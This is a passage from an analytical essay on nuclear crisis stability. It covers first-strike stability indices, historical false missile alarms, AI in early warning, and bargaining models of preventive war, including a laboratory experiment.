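The last term also counts a rival's survival as a cost, but gives it less weight than a side's own losses. Kent chose the figure 0.3 himself, and other users could change it. If each side loses 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

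The index compares the cost of going first with the cost of going second, for both sides:

index = (A's cost of going first / A's cost of going second) × (B's cost of going first / B's cost of going second).

It runs from 0, where at least one side could strike first without losing anything, to 1, where neither side gains anything by striking first. In the following cases the two sides are identical.

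| | Second-strike forces | Vulnerable forces |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the side that strikes first | 70% | 20% |
| Damage to the side that strikes second | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of going first | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Cost of going second | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| First cost divided by second | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Index | 0.73 | 0.06 |

Kent took the expected loss from waiting to be the loss from going second multiplied by the chance that the rival attacks. On that reasoning, a side should strike if it thinks the chance of attack is higher than its ratio, which here means above 85 per cent for one side and above 25 per cent for the other.

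Multiplying the two ratios together loses some of this information. The index is 0.25 if A's ratio is 0.25 and B's is 1, and also if both ratios are 0.5. But if each side has a 30 per cent chance of attacking by accident or out of madness, A should strike at once in the first case, while both should wait in the second.

Kent used the index mainly to compare forces, and some of the results surprised him. American and Soviet forces in the late 1980s scored as fairly stable. Sending submarines to sea and dispersing mobile missiles early in a crisis improved the score, although most people regard such alerts as steps towards war. The index doesn't measure how frightening an alert looks to the other side. Even some cheating on arms treaties could help, if each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were.

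Arms cuts don't always reduce the pressure to strike first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. For example, if a country scraps half its submarines and keeps the same share of the rest in port, it has fewer at sea to retaliate against an attacker.

The index was high when neither side had missile defences and when both had very strong ones. Between these extremes it fell into what Kent called a "sinkhole", which was deepest when the United States could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent showed the chart to a senior official in Reagan's missile defence programme, the official pointed near the bottom of the sinkhole and said, "This is where we want to be."

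The game theorist Barry O'Neill counted about three dozen quantitative papers on whether space-based defences would increase the temptation to strike. He wrote in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) that many of the researchers faced a problem in game theory without the right tools, and so "built fatal inconsistencies into the models". He didn't name Kent and Thaler in that passage, but their index is open to a related criticism. It measures how much each side would gain by striking first, but not whether either would expect the other to attack, which a game-theoretic model is meant to determine.

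Earlier, O'Neill (1987), in *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*, had treated the decision as a stag hunt and derived an index from a set of axioms. He concluded, much as Kent did, that defences tend to harm stability unless they are very large and their design gives the side that strikes first no advantage in attacking the other's defences. Because the two measures agree despite being built so differently, the finding probably doesn't depend on the details of either.

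### The option of backing down

In Schelling's and Kent's models, players can only attack or wait, but real leaders in a crisis can also give way. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) studied games that include this choice. He accepted that even when retaliation is certain, a leader who is sure that war is coming may see a first strike as the least bad choice. But he identified a class of games in which nobody ever strikes, although striking first is better than striking second.

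Backing down can reduce the pressure to strike first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Take the payoffs for second-strike forces, and suppose that conceding the dispute is worth −2 to the side that gives way and 2 to its rival. A leader who expects an attack gets −9 by striking first, but only −2 by conceding if his rival then stops. The rival has a strong reason to stop, because attacking would turn a gain of 2 into a loss of 9. The leader should therefore strike only if he thinks his rival is more than 93 per cent likely to attack even after he concedes. His rival can work this out too, so neither has much reason to fear an attack.

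A first-strike advantage is therefore not enough to cause war. At least one leader must also believe that he can no longer avoid war by conceding. Powell concluded that the usual debate about crisis stability focuses too narrowly on the advantage of going first.

Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, extended the result to more than two nuclear powers. His "threshold of inevitability" is how likely war has to look before a first strike is justified. With M powers, a crisis is completely stable when this threshold is above (M − 1)/M, which is 50 per cent for two powers and 89 per cent for nine. The formula reflects the fact that only one power can strike first, so two powers can't both be right to think that the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

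The 98 per cent limit in the earlier example would pass this test for nine powers, but the 5 per cent limit for vulnerable forces fails it even for two. When a limit fails the test, the guarantee no longer holds, though war won't necessarily follow.

Powell's stable games assume complete information, so each side knows the other's payoffs. In a real crisis, a leader may doubt that the rival state will stop after a concession, or that it controls all its commanders. He may also expect to lose office or his life if he gives way, in which case conceding is worth much less than −2 to him.

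Secure arsenals may also make conventional war more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which the temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Two countries that know a border clash could set off a nuclear attack have a strong reason to avoid the clash. If both arsenals are secure, the clash looks safer. Kent noticed the same tension in American policy, because the promise to defend Western Europe relied partly on Soviet fear that any invasion would get out of control.

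### A safe first strike

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that technology had turned out differently, so that submarines were easy to track, or nuclear warheads were so fragile that a distant explosion could ruin them, or nobody could detect a launch. A state might then be able to disarm its enemy without suffering retaliation, which Bostrom called a "safe first strike".

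He used it to illustrate what he called a type-2a vulnerability, a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, in a world with no strong government above the states. He defined devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

A state might strike out of greed or fear, and fear would be particularly hard to calm. Backing down protects a state only if its rival would lose something by attacking anyway. A rival that can strike safely can take the concession and then strike. Powell's way out of a crisis would then no longer work, and the players would face the very low limits in the vulnerable column.

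One weakness in the argument is that a fully successful strike might not devastate civilisation. The easier it is to destroy an enemy's weapons, the less reason an attacker has to hit cities as well. A strike that destroyed only the weapons could be a crime and a political catastrophe but still fall well short of Bostrom's definition of civilisational devastation. A strike would meet the definition if the attacker also destroyed cities to stop the enemy from rearming, or if the attack went partly wrong.

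Leaders would also probably struggle to be confident that a strike was safe, because nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 submarines, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. One surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking a nuclear reply. It didn't, although some prominent people recommended it. This is evidence against the idea that states will always use a safe first strike for gain. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would strike out of fear, because the Soviet Union had no bomb for the Americans to fear at the time, whereas in Bostrom's scenario both sides could be armed and vulnerable to attack.

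### Sensors, decoys and new shields

Some analysts believe technology is moving in the direction Bostrom imagined. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy. AI adds to the concern because it can search far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts.

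Mobile missile launchers become harder to find the longer they go unseen. If a launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour across open country, then an hour after a satellite last saw it, it could be anywhere in an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If a satellite passes every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 55 square kilometres. A large group of radar satellites, with software that recognises launchers quickly, could in principle make an otherwise hopeless search feasible.

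The side that is hiding can also improve, by using tunnels, jamming radars and building decoys. If every real launcher has nine convincing decoys, an attacker needs ten times as many warheads. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argued in a 2023 book that AI could help deceivers at least as much as searchers, for instance by showing them how to mislead an enemy's sensors. In a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would soon end mutual deterrence, because an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly everything at once while its target kept developing countermeasures.

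The sceptics have the better case on whether a disarming strike against a large arsenal would work today. But a government can feel vulnerable before it is. It can't know what its rival's sensors detect, and a rival that had learned to track its submarines would keep that secret. This doubt makes waiting seem less valuable to the government, even if all its submarines are still hidden.

Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. Krepinevich notes in *Beyond Nuclear Balance* that long-range precision weapons with conventional warheads can now carry out some strikes that once required nuclear weapons. A government might find it easier to order a conventional attack than a nuclear one, and the victim might not know whether it was the start of a disarming strike.

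Missile defence is again central to American policy. For decades the United States built its homeland defences only against small attacks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) explains the reasoning that Russia or China might fear a protected United States would feel free to attack, and so feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

President Trump's Golden Dome programme, which he ordered in January 2025, is far more ambitious. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call its space-based interceptors the most contentious part and model how many the United States would need against different adversaries. These interceptors are satellites that would ram missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. Because they keep moving in low orbit, only a few are within reach of a given launch site at any moment. A country that launches many missiles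 at once can therefore overwhelm a much larger number of satellites.

This makes Golden Dome a poor shield against a full Russian attack but possibly a useful one against a few surviving missiles, the combination that worried Kent. A smaller system might be harmless. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, thought some level of defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a minor nuclear power without upsetting the superpower balance, though the first stage of Reagan's programme seemed to exceed it. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so a defence that Russia could tolerate might still alarm China. The satellites would also be targets, and O'Neill's result suggests they would be most harmful if whoever struck first could easily shoot them down.

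Powell (2003) argued that a national missile defence would make a small hostile state more likely to back down in a crisis, but that the effect would be modest unless the defence was very good.

Limits on offensive weapons have weakened at the same time. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries have missiles that can carry more warheads than they did under the treaty. By Kent's reasoning, the effect on stability depends less on how many warheads they add than on where they put them. Adding warheads to missiles in silos would give each side more warheads to attack with and more enemy warheads it could destroy by striking first. Warheads added to submarines at sea would be much harder to destroy, although accurate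 ones could still threaten the other side's silos.

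## Warning systems and false alarms

A government whose weapons might not survive an attack can try to detect the attack early enough to fire them or get them off the ground, but the warning may be false. Schelling built his second model around this problem. Fear grows by degrees in this model, whereas in his attack game it either changes nothing or makes war certain.

### Two kinds of error

A warning system can fail to recognise an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors, but with a given system, a side that demands less evidence before reacting will miss fewer attacks and have more false alarms. Schelling used R for the chance that a side recognises a real attack in time, and B for the chance that it attacks because of a false alarm. Raising R this way also raises B, and each side picks the combination that suits it best, given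 how likely its rival is to attack.

Suppose halving the share of attacks a side misses always doubles its B. A side can miss 10 per cent of attacks with a B of 1 per cent, or 5 per cent with a B of 2 per cent. Each side loses 1 in a war, and a side caught by surprise loses another 10. Each side also has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for a reason unrelated to warnings, such as madness.

If that 2 per cent were the only danger, each side would do best with a B of 1.4 per cent. But each side's false alarms endanger the other, so each faces a 3.4 per cent chance of attack and loosens its criteria until B is about 1.8 per cent. This increases the danger to its rival, which loosens its own criteria in turn, until B settles at 2 per cent on both sides.

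B stops climbing because each side reacts only weakly to added danger. Near that point, each side raises its B by only a quarter of a point for every extra percentage point of danger. The product of the two sides' reactions is about 0.06, well below the limit of 1 in Schelling's test for stability. If each side instead raised its B by 1.2 points, the product would be 1.44, and B would keep climbing until waiting no longer made sense and both sides attacked on purpose.

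In Schelling's full equations, reactions tend to get stronger as the danger grows, because a side loses less by attacking mistakenly when war is likely anyway. So two sides that settle down in calm times may not do so in a crisis. But a rival on a hair trigger is hard to surprise, so a side loses more by attacking it mistakenly and may be more careful.

Survivable forces help here too. If the extra loss from being surprised is 1 instead of 10, B settles at 0.5 per cent instead of 2. In his 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

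### A bargain that nobody can check

When a side chooses its B, it considers the harm a false alarm would do to itself but ignores the harm to its rival. With B at 2 per cent, each side expects to lose about 0.097. If both agreed to be slower to act and cut B to 1 per cent, they would miss twice as many attacks, but each would expect to lose only about 0.088. Similarly, two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building would each be safer if both were a little slower to shoot, even with burglars around.

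Each side has an incentive to break the bargain, because secretly raising its B to 1.7 per cent cuts its own expected loss to about 0.082 and raises its partner's to about 0.101. Inspectors could count radars, but they couldn't check how long an officer would wait to be sure, or what risks a commander would accept in an emergency, so there might be no clear evidence of cheating until war broke out.

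Under Schelling's payoffs, two sides with the same baseline risk would do best to agree to have no warning systems. This conclusion depends on his assumption that the attacker gains exactly as much from a successful surprise attack as the victim loses, so detecting an attack has no net benefit for the two sides combined. It doesn't hold if a surprise attack ruins the victim and does the attacker little good.

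Schelling suggested improving the equipment, since nobody can verify criteria. Suppose one side pays for improvements that halve its rival's false alarms at any given level of sensitivity. The rival's B falls from 2 per cent to about 1.4, which lets the side that paid tighten its own criteria slightly. Its expected loss drops from about 0.097 to about 0.088, roughly the same as under the unverifiable bargain. Schelling warned that some technical improvements would leave both sides with more false alarms.

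### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile. After several false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the same trade-off as Schelling. The system had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without swamping its operators with irrelevant signals. When something appeared, officers at four command posts discussed it by telephone and brought in more senior people if they were still worried.

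| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

These steps let a government react early in ways it can reverse. They are missing from Schelling's model, in which a false alarm leads straight to an attack.

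On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack used for testing appeared on the live display at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters. The screens showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo. NORAD staff could not tell at first that the attack was fake. But satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, and officers ruled out an attack within six minutes.

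The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert that day and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told President Carter in a secret report that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's report is probably more reliable, since bomber crews did board their planes in June 1980 and later writers may have confused the two events.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the command took less than two minutes to send its bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines. A later display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. But the sensors had detected nothing, and command posts were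 seeing different numbers. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June it caused another false alarm, and the crews went back to their bombers.

During one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. call reporting about 250 incoming missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. He believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.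 The June date fits the hour and the number of missiles better, but the original account attributes the alarm to an exercise tape, which points to November.

Afterwards, Strategic Air Command tightened its rule for alerting the bombers. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert them at any sign of attack, but now usually had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors first. In Schelling's terms, the Americans lowered their own chance of a false alarm without any agreement.

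### Five missiles and a research rocket

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came closer to the process in Schelling's model, because fear had helped produce the faulty system. Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could respond. Their radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, so they added satellites that might extend it to 30. Chatham House notes that they rushed these satellites into service and that 12 had already failed.

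That night one of the satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had perhaps 8 to 15 minutes to check the reports. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a false alarm because no radar had confirmed the launches, he knew the system had faults, and he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

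Petrov could not have launched missiles himself. He reported to the warning headquarters, which reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader. If he had confirmed the attack, others might still have stopped a retaliatory launch, but they would have had less time, and an experienced officer would have told them the attack was real.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a large rocket rising from Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled an American submarine missile. Such a missile could have been meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They tracked the rocket and saw within minutes that it was heading away from Russia.

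Accounts differ greatly on how dangerous this was. President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. The Russia Matters collection *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such claims with those of Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10, partly because Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before launching anything. His view is more convincing than the alarmist one, which depends heavily on statements Yeltsin made when he had reason to remind the world of Russia's power.

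### Safeguards or luck

Brown and the two senators concluded that the American system had worked, because people had caught the machines' mistakes before anyone took an irreversible step. The Russian military drew the same conclusion about 1995. There is a good deal of truth in this, since in both American cases independent sensors contradicted the false display, as the designers had intended.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting deeper problems in the organisation, and that the same alarms might have ended worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time or relations had been more tense. In November 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown had told President Carter that better rules for the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a repeat, but those rules did not address the chip, which failed seven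 months later. About four years after the false alarms, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that false events were still occurring.

Sagan's point about tension is the stronger one. Suppose a system detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm is about 99.9 per cent likely to be false. If officials in a severe crisis put the chance of attack at one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. Officers who sensibly dismiss alarms in peacetime might therefore have good reason to believe them in a crisis, so the peacetime record gives limited reassurance about how they would respond then.

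The absence of a nuclear war is also weak evidence that false alarms carry little risk. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland registered echoes from the moon as a missile attack. If false alarms had carried a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war every year since then, the world would have had a slightly better than even chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war.

It is harder to say whether one side's alarms have made the other more likely to attack, which is what Schelling's feedback requires. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", but there is no sign that he put his forces on alert. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official said only that he hoped the Soviets had good safeguards too. The rushed Soviet satellites are better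 evidence of the feedback, although in that case it worked over years rather than minutes.

### Launch on warning today

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it also means a false alarm could start a war. In 1979, William Odom, the White House aide who wrote the NORAD memo, opposed adding this option to the American war plan. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the warning systems weren't good enough and that the missiles would only hit empty Soviet silos.

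A US president can still order a launch before incoming missiles land. In the journalist Annie Jacobsen's timeline, which Dagens' *What happens in the first minutes after a nuclear missile launch* summarised in April 2026, the president hears of a launch after about three minutes and radar confirms it after eight or nine. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the president would have at most about 20 minutes after confirmation, less the time needed to send the order and launch. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave far less. The president doesn't have to consult anyone. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* urged Congress in June 2026 to require consultation before any first use, except when an attack is truly imminent. Such a rule could prevent a reckless first strike, but a president who mistook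 a false alarm for an imminent attack could still launch without consulting anyone.

Russia can also reduce the pressure with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s. It would let a few officers in a bunker order a launch if they had lost contact with their leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to fire on a warning alone, because killing them would not prevent retaliation. The drawback is that the final decision would depend on a handful of junior people and a machine.

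Warning systems are also becoming more automated. American systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, while people judge what the signals mean. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude, and a more recent Pentagon plan to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. AI might also recognise a faulty sensor, which would have helped in 1980. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, said in June 2026 that the Pentagon was putting planning, intelligence analysis and office work ahead of nuclear operations in its adoption of AI.

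Combining sensor data could reduce false tracks, but it could also weaken the check that worked best during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers caught the errors because the raw data contradicted the processed display. If a single program merges all the data into one assessment, a mistake in it could look equally convincing at every command post. Officers may also be less likely to question a system that has been right for ten years. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew its faults.

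In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire treated the agreement as only a starting point. It applies to the decision itself, so software can still shape what the decision-maker sees. It also shares the weakness of Schelling's bargain over warning criteria, because neither government can inspect how much the other's officers rely on their machines.

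Some military planners want to use AI to predict a missile launch and disable the missile on the ground. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* calls this "left of launch" and argues that it could encourage pre-emptive strikes. A false alarm at that stage would be especially hard to catch. In 1980, officers could check whether any missile had been launched, but they couldn't use radar to check a prediction that one soon would be.

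## Why rivals cannot simply agree not to strike

Secure forces and reliable warning make waiting safer, but settling the dispute and promising not to attack would be cheaper for two rivals. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to do this. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would do better to agree on its likely outcome in advance instead of fighting. Fearon thought it explained little to show that each side expected to gain from a war, as historians often do, because each could have gained more from the right deal.

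### The range of possible bargains

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that leaves each side more than $30. This gives a *bargaining range* from $30 to $70.

The two sides don't have to be equally strong. If A had an 80 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and both would accept any split that gave A between $60 and $100. The range is still $40 wide, the combined cost of the war to both sides.

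The result assumes that states don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever they are disputing. A throne can't be divided between two princes, but Fearon thought few disputes were truly indivisible, since states can pay each other or trade concessions on other matters. Lotteries are another way to share things that can't be divided, and Mafia families have apparently used them to allocate construction contracts.

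That left him with two main explanations for war between rational states. One is private information that a state has reason to hide or exaggerate. If both sides are sure they would win the $100, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much. Before the war of 1904, Russia underestimated Japan, while Japan knew Russia's weaknesses well from its spies. Boasting would not have convinced the Russians, and revealing Japan's war plan would have made it less likely to work.

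The other explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would like to see a promise kept but at least one would gain by breaking it. This can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

### When striking first pays too well

A large first-strike advantage creates a commitment problem. Let f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and s its chance if B strikes first, and measure each side's cost of war as a share of what is at stake. A will keep a bargain only if its share is at least f minus its cost. B wins with a chance of 1 − s when it strikes first, so it needs at least 1 − s minus its own cost. Together they need more than there is to divide if

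f − s > A's cost + B's cost.

In the next table war still costs each side $20, so the combined cost is 0.4 of the stake.

| Chance of winning for whichever side strikes first | 50% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| f − s | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average value of striking first | $30 | $40 | $60 |
| A's share in a bargain that both sides will keep | $30 to $70 | $40 to $60 | No such bargain |

In the last column, each side would get $50 from an equal split but only $30 from a war in which both attack at once, so both would like to agree on the split. However, either could get $60 by attacking while the other kept to the agreement, so neither can trust the other's promise. Changing the terms would not fix this, because if B offers A $60 to stay peaceful, B is left with $40 and would gain $20 by attacking.

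Fearon compared the two sides to gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would prefer peace to a duel. A sheriff could enforce a truce. Without one, they can't rely on the threat of later revenge, as many other bargains do, because the victim would be dead.

The payoffs in the last column are those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of winning, an equal split produces a stag hunt, in which each side gets $50 in peace, $40 if it strikes first, $30 if both attack at once and $20 if it is attacked by surprise. A deal can hold in this case, and Fearon found it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach it, since they could simply talk. His view is reasonable if the states know each other's payoffs, as he assumed, but the models of private doubt described earlier show that talk may not be enough when they don't.

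A lopsided deal also breaks down more easily. By Schelling's rule, a side that gets $50 from the deal should wait unless its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. A side that gets $42 gives up only $2 by attacking a peaceful rival, so it should wait only if the chance of an attack is below about 17 per cent.

Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often eliminates every possible bargain. European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of bargains, so that bluffing or a dispute over something hard to divide is more likely to end in war.

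Very high war costs weaken the pressure to strike first. The difference between f and s can't exceed 1, so if the combined costs of war are greater than the value of what is in dispute, there is always some bargain that both sides prefer to striking first. A nuclear war over a province would meet this condition, because it would cost far more than the province is worth. In the earlier example, if war cost each side $60 instead of $20, striking first with an 80 per cent chance of winning would be worth only $20, and the range of acceptable bargains would run from $20 to $80.

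This is less reassuring if the dispute is about survival, because even a terrible war may then seem less bad than what a side could otherwise lose. The relevant harm is also the harm a side would suffer if it struck first, which may be small if it can disarm its enemy.

### Options that a rival does not yet have

A state may also want to attack because of weapons its rival hasn't built yet. Suppose A and B are dividing a territory that yields $100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the yield and give the rest to the winner. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but new weapons will raise that chance to 80 per cent from next year on.

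If B fights now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning $80 a year, which is worth $48 a year. If it waits, A will have an 80 per cent chance of winning the same $80 by fighting, so A will be able to insist on at least $64 a year. B would then have at most $36 a year.

A has good reason to buy B off, but the most it can give B before its power grows is this year's $100. That is $52 more than B would expect from a war this year, but B would lose $12 in every later year, so the payment would cover B's losses for little more than four years. A could promise to take less than $64 later, but once it had its new weapons it would do better to break the promise. B can foresee this, so it attacks now.

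Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this happens. Let D be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and d the share of the territory's value that a war would destroy. If the declining side cares enough about the future, it attacks when

D × (1 − d) > d.

The left side is what B loses by having to bargain with a stronger A, and the right side is what the two save by not fighting. Here D is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32, the right side is 0.2, and B attacks. If A's chance rose only to 60 per cent, the left side would be 0.16. B could then keep $52 a year in peace, more than the $48 it would expect from war.

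War becomes possible when power shifts faster than the rising side can compensate the declining one. Suppose B discounts future income by 5 per cent a year and A's chance of winning rises from 40 to 80 per cent in even steps over five years. A can then make waiting just worthwhile for B by letting B have the whole yield during those years. High war costs also make the condition for war harder to meet. If a war would destroy half the yield or more, no shift in power is large enough to meet it.

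Powell showed that a first-strike advantage works in the same way. A side that decides to keep talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so power shifts against it at once, faster than any arms programme could shift it. In the earlier example, where the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a side that passes up its turn immediately cuts its own chance to 20 per cent.

B attacks in this model even if it is certain that A will never attack. As Fearon put it, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would back Slav movements in the Balkans and so endanger their empire. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thought such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria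 would have had to accept it.

The rising side can gain by limiting its own growth. If A could cap its chance of winning at 60 per cent, it would get $48 a year from next year on, compared with an expected $32 a year if B attacks now. Fearon interpreted an old European practice as this kind of limit. A state that won territory would let its rivals make compensating gains. The limit has to be hard to reverse, because one that A could easily lift would be no more reliable than a promise.

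Concessions can create the same problem if they shift power to the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and one of their main reasons was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The two countries went to war. Powell found that a concession like this makes war certain only if it causes a sudden and fairly large jump in the other side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the value of what is at stake, the jump would have to be about 25 percentage points, and a few tiny islands were unlikely to change the odds that much.

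Even a stable balance may not hold if it is expensive to maintain. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that he worried the cost of deterring it indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he added, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". Powell's model supports this reasoning. If two sides together spend $25 of every $100 on deterring each other and a war would destroy only $20, at least one of them does better by fighting. But this assumes that the winner can stop arming afterwards, which is doubtful if it has other rivals to deter.

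### Preventive war in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the argument on 470 students in Nanjing, China. Each game had a rising player and a declining player, who divided ten tokens in the first stage and another ten in the second. In each stage the rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight ended the game and cancelled any earlier deal. It cost each player five tokens, and the winner took a prize of 20. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second.

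The declining player would win 11 tokens on average by fighting in the first stage. The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, when the declining player was weak. Fully rational players who cared only about their average winnings would therefore always fight in the first stage. Only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of being attacked was not a motive.

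The experimenters then changed one feature at a time. In most versions, players met a new random partner in each of 20 rounds.

| Version | Average gain from fighting at once | Prediction | Games with a first-stage war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | War | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41% |
| Binding promises about the second stage | 11 | Peace | 44% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | War | 29% |
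| Same partner in every round | 11 | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | War | 72% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 27% |

The size of the shift, the power to commit and the cost of fighting all changed the rate of war in the direction the theory predicts. But the effects were much smaller than predicted, since the theory allows only rates of zero or 100 per cent.

Rising players seem to have understood the problem. In the basic game they offered all ten tokens in more than half of the first stages, and those who reached the second stage offered almost nothing. Declining players still refused 47 per cent of the offers of ten. Those who accepted chose a sure ten tokens, an equal share of the total, over a slightly higher average payoff. Fairness can't be the only reason they accepted, because declining players refused the same offer 65 per cent of the time when fighting cost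 one token.

Binding promises reduced war less than they could have, partly because many rising players offered too little. In 42 per cent of cases they offered fewer than 11 tokens over both stages, and 60 per cent of those offers led to war, compared with 32 per cent of offers of 11 or more.
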